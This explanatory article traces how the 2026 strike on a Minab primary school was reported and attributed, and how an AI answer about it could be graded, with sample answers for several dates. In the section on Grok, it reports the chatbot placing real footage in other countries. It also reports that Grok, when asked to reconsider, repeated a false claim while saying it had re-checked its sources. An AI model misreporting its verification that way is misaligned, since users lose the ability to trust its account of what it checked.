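> An explosion destroyed much of a primary school in Minab today, according to footage that fact-checkers have traced to the building. Iranian officials say dozens of children died, and the toll may change as rescuers search the rubble. Iran blames the United States and Israel, but no outside investigator has established who was responsible.

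The draft leaves out the misfire rumour because nothing reliable supports it. If the user asks about the rumour, the model should reply that it has no reliable support, but that a misfire cannot yet be ruled out.

### What Grok told its users

Grok often got the easiest question wrong, which was whether the footage showed Minab. RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking* cites a case, found by the Catalan broadcaster 3Cat, in which Grok said a video of the aftermath showed an Islamic State attack on a school in Kabul in 2021. According to ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it*, other replies said that videos from the Minab school were from Peshawar in 2014 and that a picture of the victims' graves was from Jakarta.

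These mistakes supported a rumour on X that the strike had never happened. RTÉ suggests that such rumours shaped Grok's answers. That is plausible, but Grok might also have matched the images wrongly without the rumour.

Other Grok replies were right and cited Factnameh. ASL19 counted three Grok replies that mentioned Factnameh on 27 February, 147 on 28 February and 214 on 1 March. The total reached 560 by 8 April, in 17 languages. ASL19 counted replies on all subjects, whether or not they were correct. The figures are small compared with the 1.8 million mentions of Grok that RTÉ found for 28 February alone. But they show that Grok could find reliable fact checks during the same days that it was wrongly placing the footage in other countries.

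The wording of a question also affected the answers. When users asked about a fake video of missiles falling on Israel, Grok called it real in English and linked it to Gaza in Arabic. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told ASL19 that Grok guesses what an image shows partly from the words in the question. He recommends asking narrow questions, such as what text is visible and what someone would need to confirm elsewhere.

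A model can follow the same advice when a user asks only "Is this real?" It can describe what is visible, compare the building with dated pictures of the school, and say whether they match. If it can't make that comparison, answering "I can't confirm where this was filmed" is much better than naming a city and a year.

Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that chatbots usually give better answers when users tell them to look at the evidence again. But when X's head of product told Grok to reconsider its claim that a real video of burning drainage canals in Tehran showed a 2017 wildfire in California, Grok repeated the claim and replied that it had checked its sources again. A second attempt should therefore look for evidence against the first answer.

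### Ten days later

By 10 March the evidence pointed to the United States. Reuters had reported on 5 March that American military investigators thought US forces were probably responsible. On 8 March Bellingcat identified an American Tomahawk cruise missile in a video of a strike next to the school.

The video came from Mehr, a semi-official Iranian news agency with a strong motive to publish it. But outsiders could independently check the location and the type of missile, and the United States was the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks.

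The video showed a missile hitting the naval base, not the school. The New York Times (2026) used satellite images and other footage to conclude that a precision strike had damaged the school at around the same time as the attacks on the base. A single stray Iranian missile would not explain precise hits on several buildings. This evidence was strong, but the claim still required an inference, so it gets a 2 for that date.

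Trump had said on 7 March that Iran was responsible, and he later suggested that Iran had Tomahawks too. A president can ask his own military what happened, so his statement could have been important evidence. But he gave no support for it, and his secretaries of state and defence were saying only that the matter was under investigation. His statement therefore did not improve the grade of the misfire claim. A suitable answer on 10 March would have been:

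> American forces probably fired the missile that hit the school in Minab on 28 February. Experts have identified an American Tomahawk in a video of a strike on the naval base next door, and Reuters reports that US military investigators suspect US forces were responsible. President Trump blames Iran but has given no evidence. Iranian officials say more than 150 people died, most of them children, but no outside body has confirmed the total.

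The next day several outlets reported that the military had preliminarily found the United States responsible. Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel (2026), in *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*, relied on one unnamed official, and The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) relied on two. The same official may have spoken to both outlets, and all the officials were describing one inquiry, so a system should group the reports together. The reports are still strong evidence because the officials were describing findings against their own side.

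Later publications also differed in what they added. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) responds to the reported findings and calls for reform, so it does not separately confirm who fired. Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) includes its own analysis of satellite images. An image from December 2025 shows people in front of the school and a wall around it, which is evidence that the building was in civilian use before the strike.

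### One school and many death tolls

Sources still disagreed on the death toll long after the evidence on who fired had become clear. On 11 March, Bowman and colleagues reported at least 165 deaths and The Intercept at least 175. In July, members of the U.S. Senate (2026) wrote that at least 175 people had been killed, including about 120 children. ASL19 reports that 160 children and five staff were killed.

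The number 168 also refers to different counts in different sources. In OHCHR's *Statement by UN Human Rights Chief Volker Türk* (2026), it is a reported total that includes teachers and other staff. The Californian broadcaster KEYT cites Iranian state media for a count of 168 children plus 14 adults. A program that only matched numbers would treat these two reports as agreeing, although their totals differ by 14.

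In April Minab's prosecutor announced a final toll of 156: 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic worker and an unborn child. Provincial officials had earlier put the toll at about 165. A government that wanted to inflate the toll would have had little reason to lower it, and the breakdown gives outsiders something to check, so the letter in the table rises from D to C.

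The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran seems to use the same total. The Associated Press's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission counted at least 178 civilians killed in two strikes, including 22 in the city of Lamerd. That leaves 156 for Minab, the same number the prosecutor gave. The mission probably adopted his figure, in which case the two are not independent counts.

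The mission had been less accurate in its first days on the case. On 4 March it said that most victims appeared to be schoolgirls (TimesLIVE, 2026). The Iranian judiciary's news agency had already published a count of 66 boys and 54 girls, which was closer to the final figures. Iran, though a party to the war, had better access on this point because its officials were identifying the bodies.

### What a model could answer now

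The most recent official finding came from the UN mission on 17 September 2026. Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that the mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" US forces were responsible for the attack. Criminal courts require a higher standard, proof beyond reasonable doubt. *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (Lotz, 2026) adds that the mission asked the United States for information and got no response.

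The US government rejected the report, but in the statements that Associated Press quotes, it attacks the UN Human Rights Council and Iran's conduct without offering another account of who hit the school. Those statements are therefore weak evidence against the finding. Central Command denied striking Lamerd on the same day but has not similarly denied hitting the school, which is modest evidence that it cannot deny it.

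American officials have also come close to admitting it. According to Lotz, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress in May that the attack "correlated" with a US strike. In June Trump said that "mistakes are made" and that nobody had done it on purpose. Neither statement is a formal admission, but both go against American interests and are hard to reconcile with Trump's claim in March that Iran was responsible.

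The Pentagon still has not released its own report. An official quoted by KEYT said investigators had submitted their findings to Central Command in April, and attributed the delay to the need to examine failures going back years. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon would withhold its findings until after 3 November at the earliest. Crust News takes a side in its headline, so a model should find and cite Bloomberg's report instead. On 9 November the Pentagon still said its investigation was continuing.

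Why the strike happened is a separate question. The UN mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, while American officials describe an accident caused by outdated intelligence. Both can be true, because the people who chose the target may have thought the building belonged to the naval base. The mission accused the United States of recklessness, not of knowingly attacking a school. A model should therefore state who fired, but attribute the claim that the strike was a war crime. In early December 2026 it could answer:

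> American forces hit the primary school in Minab on 28 February 2026, according to video and satellite evidence, a UN inquiry and officials familiar with the US military's preliminary findings. Iranian prosecutors put the toll at 156, including 120 children, but there is no agreed independent count. The UN mission calls the strike a war crime, and Washington rejects its report. The Pentagon had not published its own findings as of 9 November. Those findings may explain why the school was a target.

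If the Pentagon accepts responsibility in its report, only the last sentence of the answer will need to change. If the Pentagon blames Iran, the model should report that and compare the new evidence with the missile identification and the satellite images before changing its verdict.
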